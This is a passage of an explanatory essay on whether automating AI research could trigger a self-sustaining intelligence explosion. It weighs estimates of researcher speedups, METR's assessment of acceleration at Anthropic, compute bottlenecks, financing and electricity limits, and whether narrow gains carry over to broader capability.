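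Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give the possibility of an explosion more weight in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They consider AI systems that can handle all of AI development, from choosing the research questions to testing the finished model. Cunningham and colleagues point out that Eth and Davidson's estimates of past progress do not meet the condition either. The additional progress needed to meet it would have to come from the AI systems doing the research.

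Cunningham and colleagues propose a second method for the middle step, which multiplies the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers by the value of a more capable AI relative to extra copies of the old one. Earlier studies imply that one ECI point is worth as much as running 15 to 30 percent more copies. If research were fully automated and consisted only of AI labour, each point would add 15 to 30 percent to research effort, enough to reach the threshold at the low end and double it at the high end. If half the money still had to go on experiments, each point would add 7.5 to 15 percent, which would at most just reach the threshold. The 15 to 30 percent is only a rough estimate, because it comes from dividing the results of two separate studies of older models. Still, the calculation suggests that Eth and Davidson and their critics disagree largely about how much of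 research will consist of thinking and how much of waiting for experiments.

Even a loop that passes the test need not produce a singularity in the strict sense. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), also from Forethought, focuses on *generation time*, the time one trip around the loop takes. Capabilities can reach infinity in finite time only if generation time rapidly approaches zero, which cannot happen if building a new model always takes at least a month. Progress could still be faster than exponential. Capability might double in the first month, triple in the second and quadruple in the third, and still be finite on every future date.

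### How much faster do researchers work?

The middle step depends on how much AI speeds up the people who use it. Researchers have studied this for several years, with very different results.

An influential 2025 study by Joel Becker and colleagues found that AI tools made experienced open-source programmers less productive. The tools have improved a great deal since then, and people now report better results from them. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, asked technical workers how much AI had increased their speed and the value of what they produced around March 2026. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the answers came to between 1.4 and 2 times. That is much less than the fourfold gain at Anthropic. Anthropic's engineers have better models and more practice using them, but they may also be more enthusiastic about their own product.

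Records of work avoid some of the problems with self-reports. Anthropic disclosed that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) put this figure into several standard economic models, and in all of them coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's effective output. In a simplified version of this reasoning, if code has a weight of one third in research and the other work stays the same, eight times the code yields 8^(1/3) = 2 times the research.

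Kwa has to assume that a line of code written in 2026 is as useful and concise as one written before 2025. This is doubtful, because people will commission programs of little value when AI makes them cost almost nothing. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his conclusion. Kwa also notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

Evidence on what AI can do alone gives less reason to expect self-improvement to keep accelerating. METR compared what humans and AI agents achieve for the same money on NanoGPT, a public project in which contributors compete to train a small language model fastest. From interviews with contributors, METR estimated that each 1 percent increase in training speed costs about $2,500 in human labour. Agents found their first improvements cheaply, but after a few thousand dollars, further spending on them achieved almost nothing, while human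 researchers kept making progress. Cunningham compares the agents to apple pickers who quickly strip the low branches. However, the agents' results come from a single run, and a better model may find harder improvements.

The experiment also leaves out most of what happens in a laboratory, where people and AI work together. Measuring that would require the same researchers to work with and without AI under controlled conditions. According to The Decoder, METR considers such an experiment hard to organise but extremely informative. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the easier method of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both.

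### Fifteen minutes at OpenAI

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a September 2026 guest essay on Noahpinion, that AI's self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He expects AI to improve very fast compared with almost any other technology, and to become superhuman in fields where machines can check their own answers, such as formal mathematics. He doubts that this will become a runaway process without a major conceptual breakthrough.

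Naam's gap, a factor of 5 to 10, is much wider than the one in Cunningham and colleagues' estimate, where 9 percent has to become 15 percent and the loop falls short by a factor of less than 2. If AI had doubled research productivity over those 16 ECI points, their gap would be about 3.5. With their other values unchanged, a gap as wide as Naam's would require AI to have made research only 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive. That is possible, but it is near or below the bottom of METR's survey range.

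Naam's most original evidence comes from data OpenAI released about its own research. The company grouped tasks by how long they would take a person, and recorded how often its models finished them with and without human help. Even on tasks of less than 15 minutes, the models succeeded without help only 86 percent of the time. Over the first seven months of 2026, they succeeded 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes, and July was no better than the average. Estimates based on benchmarks are much higher. METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from the spring, could complete 80 percent of programming tasks that take people three hours. Naam extrapolates from ECI scores that the equivalent figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is about four hours, 16 times the figure from OpenAI's real research.

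Naam acknowledges that the two sets of tasks are not directly comparable, but his comparison still gives strong reason not to infer progress in AI research from benchmarks. The flat trend through July is harder to interpret because people tend to give a better assistant harder work, so success rates can stay flat while the assistant improves.

An AI agent can be useful to researchers without being able to work alone. Suppose an agent completes half of the eight-hour tasks it attempts, and a researcher needs half an hour to check each result. The agent fails far too often to run a laboratory, but it saves an average of three and a half hours per task. Naam similarly observes that Anthropic's models take part in or lead more than 90 percent of the company's research tasks but complete none entirely by themselves. Acceleration could in principle sustain itself without AI ever working alone,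 as long as AI adds enough to research. OpenAI's data are therefore strong evidence against claims that AI is about to build its successors unaided, but weaker evidence against a strong feedback loop.

Noahpinion also lists Naam's argument that AI progress showed no sign yet of accelerating. In November, METR published evidence that it was accelerating at one company.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

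Staff from METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. It accepted no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

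METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times the earlier rate or as high as 3 times. The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the result as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

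METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. In May, Benjamin Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to tell whether one had started, because the impressive Mythos model might have benefited from an unusually large and unsustainable increase in training compute. METR guesses that AI itself accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, but calls that number very uncertain. Factors other than AI probably influenced the first part of the acceleration, in late 2025.

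If compute is still growing at its old rate, algorithmic progress has sped up by much more than the headline figure of 1.9 times. On the figures above, compute would add about 10 ECI points a year and algorithms about 7, for a total of 17. Multiplying that total by 1.9 gives about 32. If compute still supplied 10 of those points, algorithms would have to supply 22, about three times as many as before. This assumes that the old division still applies and that Anthropic's index behaves like Epoch's, but the direction of the effect is clear.

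However, the estimate depends on the method used. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable methods give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got only 1.4. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warns that the index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate real improvement, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. But the estimate could prove too low if Anthropic automates more of its research.

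The case for acceleration also relies on unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at released models could argue that there was a single jump with Mythos and otherwise no change in pace, but he thinks the unreleased models make that argument untenable. Those models also account for much of the difference between METR's figure and Anthropic's. In September, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in the technical document for Opus 5.5, but did not say its pace had doubled. In the document for a later model, Haiku 5.5, the figure was 1.7, or 1.9 with the newest internal models included.

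Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this makes the work harder to verify, but defended the removal, saying the details are commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but added that it is hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up the research.

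Anthropic's earlier public statements understated how much AI was speeding up its research, even though a company about to sell shares might like investors to hear that its research is accelerating. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2, and it considered it plausible that the overall factor was above 2, as Markus Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's judgment that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration". In a companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's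 Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

METR's finding is therefore reasonable evidence that AI has substantially sped up research at one leading company, but it does not show that the acceleration can sustain itself. A company whose research has doubled in speed may stay at the new speed. Part of AI's contribution came from better models, and part probably came from running many more of them at once, as OpenAI did when it increased the share of its computing used by coding agents 100-fold. No company can repeat that increase every six months for long. Once it stops, any further acceleration would have to come from better models.

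The interviews and staff polls suggest that these gains are growing. People using Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. By Cunningham and colleagues' numbers, self-sustaining acceleration requires research productivity to double within 4.5 ECI points. If the staff estimates were accurate, and the newer model scored less than 4.5 points above Mythos 5, AI would already be improving itself fast enough to keep accelerating.

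But METR treats the answers as very weak evidence. They came from informal Slack polls that people answered without much thought, and speeding up individuals does not necessarily speed up the company by the same amount. If research as a whole had become 12 times as fast, it would be hard to explain why models were improving only twice as quickly. METR also found that Anthropic's researchers still use AI mainly as an assistant, with signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more.

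METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this conclusion because its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment. In August 2025, METR had asked experts and forecasters with strong track records how likely it was that the growth rate of effective computing power, which combines chips and algorithms, would triple by 2029. The median answer was 20 percent among experts and 8 percent among forecasters. The upper end of METR's range for Anthropic has already reached a tripling, though only at one company and on one kind of task.

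### Will AI research go the way of mathematics?

AI's self-improvement loop may still be too weak, but the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in November that it could strengthen very quickly. In a passage quoted by Noahpinion, he cites mathematics as the precedent. In 2023, AI models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2026, OpenAI reported that its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. Patel thinks the same will happen wherever people can check the answers and give AI thousands of rounds of practice. He thinks much of AI research is like this because it rewards persistence and connecting ideas from neighbouring fields.

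Once AI matches the best human researchers, he expects algorithmic progress to become radically faster. Current systems already work at about ten times human speed, and automated researchers would not need nights or weekends off. He estimates each would do roughly 50 times as much work per week as a person. (Working all 168 hours of the week instead of 40, at ten times the speed, gives a factor of 42.) They could also build tens of thousands of times as many practice environments for training new models.

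AI's self-improvement loop is weak at present, but mathematics gives a good reason not to extrapolate that weakness very far. Averages over the past two years would have badly underestimated what AI was about to do in that field. AI also shows signs of improving at research judgement, which many people expected to remain a human strength. Anthropic compared its models' decisions in AI research with those of its own researchers. Its 2025 models beat the researchers half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time in April 2026.

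Other evidence suggests that the analogy is incomplete. In published tests, models outperform people given 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, but often fail at complex debugging. In a 2026 study by Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra, AI attempted whole research projects and showed weaknesses in both choosing what to pursue and carrying it out. McCandlish, too, reports METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

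The larger difference is that a computer can check a formal proof by manipulating symbols alone, while finding out whether a new training method produces a better model usually requires training one. The most important methods may show their value only at full scale, and a researcher who thinks 50 times as fast does not make a full-scale training run finish 50 times sooner.

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about a third of the cost of developing models goes to researchers' pay. If that share reflects the weight of human work in research, and the other inputs stay fixed, then 50 times as much labour raises research effort by a factor of 50^(1/3), or about 3.7. That would be a very large jump for any field of science, and considerably more than the doubling that METR found at Anthropic. To keep accelerating after that, each new generation of AI would have to bring another gain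 that more than offsets the growing difficulty of the problems, while most of the remaining cost is computing power, which faster thinking does not supply.

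## Who pays for the computing power that faster research needs?

An automated researcher needs computer chips to run, to test its ideas in experiments, and to train a full-sized model once an idea works. Better software lets a laboratory do more with the chips it already has, but beyond that somebody has to buy more. So far most of the money has come from investors and from technology companies with large profits from other businesses. This spending is growing far faster than the economy, so it can keep growing for long only if AI earns enough to pay for it.

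### What the chips are for

AI laboratories tend to be more short of chips than of researchers. *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, an early 2025 essay in Inference Magazine, quotes a member of Google DeepMind's Gemini team who guessed that the programme would go about five times faster with ten times the computing power. That implies an elasticity of research speed to computing power of about 0.7, since 10^0.7 is about 5, and leaves about 0.3 for people and everything else. One person's guess is weak evidence, but the 0.3 is close to the weight of one third suggested by researchers' share of development costs.

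A chip that runs an AI researcher cannot run an experiment at the same time. This is a problem for any scenario in which millions of AI researchers suddenly share a fixed number of machines. But the essay goes too far in concluding that a laboratory should run no copies of an AI whose ideas are only as good as those of the best people. Researchers spend much of their day writing and fixing code, and OpenAI has given coding agents much more of its research computing, presumably because it found the trade worthwhile.

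Inference Magazine also guessed, very roughly, that laboratories use 60 percent of their computing power to serve customers, 30 percent to train the next model and 10 percent for experiments. But Anthropic spent about 27 percent of its computing bill on serving customers in the first half of 2026. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that final training runs took 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, and experiments took the other 90 percent. If that is right, experiments use far more chips than Inference Magazine assumed, which makes its concern about them more serious.

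Models of the feedback loop often leave this problem out. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two ways better technology helps: AI does more research per chip, and it takes over tasks that previously only people could do. Both concern how well AI labour replaces human labour. The paper leaves open when a shortage of chips for training or experiments would prevent an intelligence explosion.

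### Can more thinking replace more experiments?

Suppose a laboratory gets far more researchers but no more chips. The newcomers can design experiments more carefully, discard bad ideas earlier and test the rest on small models. But eventually they have to queue for the same machines. How much they achieve depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power.

Dwarkesh Patel expects each automated researcher to do the work of about 50 people. The table shows how much faster research would go with 50 times the labour and the same chips, assuming labour has a weight of one third.

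| Elasticity of substitution | Speed of research |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | 11 times as fast |
| 1 | 3.7 times |
| 0.5 | 1.5 times |
| Close to 0 | No faster |

At 0.5, even a million times the labour would not push the speed past 1.5.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) was the first attempt to estimate this elasticity for AI research. It used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering staff numbers, pay, the rental price of chips and the computing power behind each company's models. Whitfill and Wu estimated how much more computing power per employee a company used as employees became more expensive relative to chips. They found an elasticity of 2.58, which means that labour and computing power can easily replace each other.

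Whitfill and Wu also tried a second version, which counts experiments the size of a leading model instead of raw computing power. Each such experiment needs more chips as leading models grow. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing unless the number of large experiments grows too.

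The same history supports both answers, depending on whether the price is measured per computation or per full-size experiment. Computation became much cheaper relative to wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on it, as buyers do when they can easily switch to whatever is cheaper. But suppose the price of a computation falls by 30 percent a year while the largest training run grows fourfold. A full-size experiment then costs 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 times as much as it did the year before. By that measure, companies spent a growing share of their money on something that was getting more expensive, which suggests they could not do without it.

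The data are too weak to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much computing power each company used for research, so they relied on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024 and assumed that research used a third as much as training in every company and every year. If the true ratio was different but constant, the error would not distort their estimates. If the ratio changed, both estimates could be wrong, the second badly so, because the assumption effectively fixes the number of full-sized experiments for a decade.

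The higher estimate also depends on how the price of computing power is calculated. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu used a different method. They describe the result as qualitatively similar, but a value below one means that a shortage of chips eventually limits research. With 27 observations, 0.89 cannot be distinguished from one. Whitfill and Wu later joined Cunningham's group, which calls their findings inconclusive.

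Whitfill and Wu show that with an elasticity above one, software alone could produce an explosion if the returns to research are high enough. With an elasticity below one, an explosion would require ideas to become so much easier to find as knowledge accumulates that even a fixed staff of human researchers could set one off. They consider this condition fairly implausible.

A less demanding way around the limit is to learn more from small experiments. A laboratory that can predict how a full-sized model will behave from runs a thousandth of the size can do a thousand experiments for the price of one. Researchers already work this way and the estimates reflect it, so AI would loosen the limit only if it kept getting better at such predictions.

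### Improvements that appear only at scale

Some of the most valuable improvements are hard to spot in small experiments. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to work out where the gains in algorithmic efficiency between 2012 and 2023 came from, which an earlier estimate had put at 22,000-fold in total. They took a small language model, swapped its modern components for older ones, and measured how much more computing power it needed to do equally well. All the improvements they tested added up to only a 7.9-fold gain.

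Size explains much of the difference. In experiments with Transformers, the design behind today's language models, and LSTMs, the older design they replaced, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as a modern Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to the computing budgets of 2023 suggests that the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers cut the computing power needed by a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and the amount of training data cuts it by a further factor of 3.7, and improvements that work equally well at any size cut it by another factor of 2.6.

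Together, these gains multiply efficiency by about 3,360, which is nearly 12 doublings. The two improvements that grow with scale account for 88 percent of those doublings. On a very small computing budget, however, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better algorithms brought perhaps a 20-fold gain over the period, less than better hardware did.

This undermines the usual division of AI progress into more chips and better algorithms. A laboratory with a fixed number of chips might find a much better method and gain little from it. It might not even recognize the method as better, because the advantage would not show up in a small test. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a formula in which capability equals computing power multiplied by either algorithm quality or computing power, whichever is lower. With 100 units of computing power, raising algorithm quality from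 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing unless computing power also increases.

The evidence for this has limits. The largest model that Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million parameters, a tiny fraction of a commercial model's size, so the 352-fold figure depends on extrapolating far beyond the data. Their study also stops at 2023, so it doesn't cover recent reasoning models. Cunningham and colleagues point out that laboratories may have found methods that suit large scale because they were scaling up so quickly. If chips became scarce, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that suit a fixed budget.

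### The bill

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, 77 percent more than in 2025, according to a Financial Times count reported by Tom's Hardware. Data centres are the main reason for the increase, though the total also includes spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. AI laboratories rent much of their computing power from these companies.

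A few more years of such growth would make the sums enormous. The table shows projected spending if it keeps growing by 77 percent a year and if it triples every year.

| Trillions of dollars | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing 77% a year | 0.7 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 4.0 | 7.1 |
| Tripling every year | 0.7 | 2.2 | 6.5 | 19.6 | 58.7 |

The United States produces roughly $32 trillion a year and the world about $118 trillion. Spending of $7.1 trillion would be 22 percent of American output or 6 percent of the world's. At $19.6 trillion, the shares would be 61 and 17 percent. The world puts about a quarter of its output into investment of every kind, including houses, roads and factories, and $19.6 trillion would be about two thirds of that investment.

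Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year. Spending can grow more slowly than capacity because chips keep delivering more computing power per dollar. If that stopped, spending would have to more than triple every year to keep capacity growing at its present pace.

Companies can pay for computing power from revenue, by selling shares or by borrowing. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI laboratories have roughly tripled their revenue each year, but that investors have financed most of the laboratories' spending. Anthropic has begun to depart from this pattern, since its revenue in the first half of 2026 was nearly twice its computing bill. Outsiders cannot make the same comparison for OpenAI or check how much cash it expects to burn.

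A company can raise large sums by selling a small stake as long as investors believe in its future. At its listing valuation of $1.5 trillion, Anthropic could raise $30 billion by selling 2 percent of the company. At a tenth of that valuation, it would have to sell 20 percent to raise the same sum. Investors who expect rapid progress therefore help to fund it, but a fall in share prices could slow research even if the research itself had met no setbacks.

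A company that borrows $100 billion at 7 percent interest to buy chips, and repays the loan over the five years it expects to use them, owes about $24 billion a year whether or not customers want what the chips produce. Alphabet can cover such payments from advertising, and Microsoft from office software. A laboratory that depends on usage fees for its models, and keeps cutting its prices, is a riskier borrower.

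Customers could in principle pay the whole cost. OpenAI and Anthropic together earn about $118 billion a year at their latest rates. If that tripled every year, it would pass $9 trillion by 2030, more than even the $7.1 trillion in the table. But that is about 8 percent of today's world output, and customers could afford it only if AI made them far more productive or they cut a great deal of other spending.

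### Running out of GDP

The economist Basil Halperin, one of Cunningham's co-authors, calls this problem "running out of GDP". Investment in AI has been growing much faster than the economy, so its share of output keeps rising. Because that share cannot rise forever, investment must eventually slow to roughly the growth rate of the economy, unless AI has made the economy grow faster. Halperin worries that productivity may not grow quickly enough to support ever-larger spending on AI research.

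Nobody knows the largest share of world output that societies will spend on computing, but the exact limit has surprisingly little effect on how long spending can keep growing at its past pace. The $725 billion is about 0.6 percent of world output. If it grows by 77 percent a year while the world economy grows by 5 percent in nominal terms, it reaches 5 percent of output in four years and 10 percent in a little over five. Doubling the limit therefore allows only another 16 months of growth at that pace.

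Computing power would still grow after that, because chips would keep improving. If spending grew by 5 percent a year and the price of a computation fell by 30 percent a year, a laboratory could buy 1.5 times as much computing power each year as the year before, whereas training compute has historically grown four- or fivefold a year. On the earlier figures for the Epoch Capabilities Index, this slower growth would add fewer than 3 points a year instead of about 10. Better algorithms have been adding roughly another 7 points a year, but if Gundlach and colleagues are right, that contribution would shrink too.

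A speaker in Epoch AI's *AI in 2040* expects the fivefold yearly growth in computing power to slow within about two years, and thinks it has probably already dropped below that rate. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, but spending plans for 2026 show little sign of restraint.

The argument is strongest against forecasts that extend recent AI trends for another decade without accounting for their cost. It is weaker against predictions of an intelligence explosion within two or three years, since on these figures the money would last that long. It does not count against an explosion in software alone, if a fixed supply of chips turns out not to be a major obstacle.

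### Electricity, memory and neighbours

Physical limits could slow the growth of computing capacity before financial ones do. Suppose capacity keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, while each year's new chips do 40 percent more work for the same electricity than the previous year's. Data centres' demand for power would then grow about 2.4-fold a year, or roughly 30-fold in four years. Power stations and grid connections often take more than four years to build.

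Memory is another constraint. The leading AI chips need stacks of very fast memory, nearly all of which comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, and a new memory factory takes years to build. When demand exceeds what the factories can make, extra spending mostly raises prices at first. A laboratory can then double its computing budget without doubling its computing power, so forecasts of computing power based on spending alone will be too high.

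Local opposition has also started to affect data centre construction. Cunningham and colleagues cite The Economist's finding that it led developers to cancel at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026, and that cancellations over three years came to $85 billion. That is only about 12 percent of what the four largest companies planned to spend in 2026 alone, and some developers will have built elsewhere. So far, opposition seems to delay construction more than it limits the total. But delays make exponential growth harder to sustain, and data centres become harder to place as they get larger and more numerous.

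### When better AI pays for its own chips

All these limits assume that the money comes from outside. But AI also earns money, which buys more computing power, which makes better AI. This loop already exists within companies. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in nearly seven times what it spent on computing power for customers. Using a chip to serve customers makes it unavailable for research at the time, but the revenue can buy several chips the following year.

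Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition for self-sustaining acceleration that includes this loop. The strengths of the software loop and the financial loops must add up to more than 1. They leave estimating this to future work, but the values they use elsewhere allow a rough attempt.

With those values, the software loop contributes about 0.6 (9 percent divided by the required 15), so money has to contribute the other 0.4. Suppose a model that is one ECI point better increases a laboratory's budget by a fraction *b*. The bigger budget pays for more training, which contributes 6.5 × *b*. It also pays for more experiments and more AI researchers. If computing power makes up two thirds of research costs, these contribute another 6.5 × 2/3 × *b*. The total is about 10.8 × *b*, which reaches 0.4 when *b* is just under 4 percent.

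A successful company can easily meet that requirement. At 4 percent a point, the budget would have to less than double over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was more than seven times its revenue in all of 2025. Better models were only part of the reason, since the company also had more chips to serve customers and may have taken some customers from rivals. Even so, the feedback loop through revenue looks strong enough to matter.

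The same requirement is much harder to meet for the whole economy. Those 16 points would have to raise world output by around 80 percent, and they plainly had no such effect. Halperin's argument is about this difference between a single company and the whole economy. A company can grow by attracting money, chips and customers from everybody else. Once AI spending takes up several percent of world output, there is much less left to attract, and the industry can grow quickly only if the economy does.

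*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which progress in one field makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research in every field. Growth becomes explosive if these two effects together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and 5 percent of research in other fields leads to a singularity within six years.

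The result seriously challenges the view that diminishing returns rule out an explosion, because a feedback loop that is too weak in software alone can still produce one with modest help from the rest of the economy. Bottlenecks do not reverse this result if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. But the argument depends heavily on that condition, and the simulation assumes the automation of software research rather than predicting it.

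An explosion driven by the economic loop also depends on ordinary sales. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues write in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, an article for general readers, that the boost comes when AI is deployed throughout the economy, both in other sciences and in the production of goods and services. An AI used only in the laboratory can improve algorithms, but it cannot raise the output that pays for the next data centre. Unreliable products or reluctant customers would therefore slow this kind of explosion directly.

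Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* suggests that feedback loops involving chips, though slower than one in software alone, may be more likely to sustain acceleration. It estimates the chance that a loop could do so at about 50 percent for software alone, about 65 percent if AI also designs better chips, and about 80 percent if it helps produce more of them. These estimates are judgements and apply only once AI research has been automated. They make sense because a loop that includes chip production can relieve the shortage of computing power that might stop a software loop.

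A feedback loop in which better AI brings in money for more computing power is slower than one in which better AI helps find better algorithms. A laboratory can put a better algorithm to use within days or weeks. To turn a better model into more computing power, it has to win customers or investors, order chips and wait for a data centre. If existing factories can't make enough chips, it also has to wait for new factories. Suppose each trip around either loop improves AI by 20 percent. AI then improves by a factor of about 2.1 in a year if a trip takes three months, but by less than 10 percent a year if a trip takes two years.

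## Does faster AI research produce AI that is useful everywhere else?

If AI research does begin to accelerate by itself, and somebody pays for the chips, the immediate product will be better algorithms. These may not help anyone run a hospital or negotiate a supply contract, though many people in the industry assume they will. Tom Reed notes in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast, predicts systems vastly better than the best humans at every cognitive task within a year of the full automation of coding.

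### Two kinds of ability

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between narrow and broad capabilities in their model. Better algorithms improve both, but only narrow capability, the kind that is useful in AI research, helps find further improvements to the algorithms. Broad capability therefore does not appear in the condition for self-sustaining acceleration. In principle, a laboratory could meet that condition with an AI that has no use outside AI research.

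Broad capability accelerates too if each algorithmic gain keeps improving it by the same proportion, but it may not if that proportion shrinks. In the opening section's invented example, each doubling takes 80 percent as long as the last, so infinitely many fit into five years. If algorithmic efficiency doubles on that schedule and every doubling makes AI 10 percent more useful in ordinary work, its usefulness also becomes infinite by the end of the fifth year. But if the first doubling adds 10 percent, the second 7 percent, the third 4.9 percent, and so on, AI is less than 40 percent more useful by then, even though algorithmic efficiency is infinite.

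Cunningham and colleagues think the share could shrink because practical skills depend on data that laboratories lack. Computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation problems, so larger models may become superhuman at improving algorithms but remain mediocre elsewhere. They consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. A narrow acceleration would still have real effects, because easily checked tasks include much of programming and mathematics. They imagine breakthroughs in computational chemistry alongside slow progress in messier fields.

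They also say that an AI pursuing higher benchmark scores might discover how to learn from far fewer examples, or how to keep learning while it works. Either discovery could quickly turn narrow progress into broad progress, because the missing data would matter much less.

### Growth spurts

AI may also improve some parts of AI research but not others. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost $50 million each, and AI can improve only the second. The first time AI halves the cost of the second process, the total falls from $100 million to $75 million, and overall efficiency rises by 33 percent. The next two halvings raise it by a further 20 percent and then 11 percent. The total never falls below $50 million, so overall efficiency can at most double.

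Cunningham and colleagues call this a *growth spurt*. Progress accelerates while the process AI can improve makes up much of the cost, then stalls unless AI learns to improve the other process too. A spurt can also end because an algorithm reaches a natural limit. For example, a program that already runs at half of a chip's theoretical speed can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in making a finished model run faster, and less with new model designs, which are expensive to test.

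A temporary speedup in AI progress initially looks the same as the start of a lasting acceleration. METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before is consistent with either. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, where a temporary speedup is most likely.

### Skill without practice

Reed argues that AI gets good at the tasks it can practise, and that it is not developing a general intelligence that underlies these separate skills. Much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks in a practice environment and learns from its scores. Mechanize, a company that builds such environments, says that one engineer spends a week on each one to fix a single failure observed in a leading model. If models generalised well from practice, AI companies would hardly need to fix failures one at a time.

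Reed argues that for most work, there are no examples to train a model on. Without examples, a model gains nothing from being able to learn more from each one. Programmers have left a record of their work on the internet because a program is text, but people in other occupations have left mostly descriptions and advice. Reed writes that there is "no Github for closing a Series B" (a round of venture funding), and he compares learning from descriptions and advice to training a chess program on commentary instead of games.

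Reed does not think an isolated laboratory can make up for this with simulations. Its researchers could not tell whether skill in the simulation would carry over to the real task. Even in programming, he notes, software maintainers would reject almost half of the AI-written changes that pass the automatic graders of SWE-bench, a popular test. Some of the information also does not exist until people act. For example, what customers will pay for a new product depends on choices they have not made yet, a point Reed associates with the economist Friedrich Hayek.

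Reed concludes that the data will come only from deploying AI throughout the economy, unless laboratories rebuild parts of the economy themselves. His essay's title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. An AI that improves itself against benchmarks would seem to approach superintelligence while its scores became a less accurate measure of what it could do outside the benchmarks.

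The argument about practice depends on how well models generalise, and Reed admits that he may have misjudged reinforcement learning. He relies partly on AI companies' failure to show that it generalises well, but they have commercial reasons to keep such results secret. His argument about markets is stronger for some jobs than for others. Nobody can simulate the demand for a product that does not exist, but a laboratory can write realistic bookkeeping exercises, because the rules of bookkeeping are public.

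### A better learner

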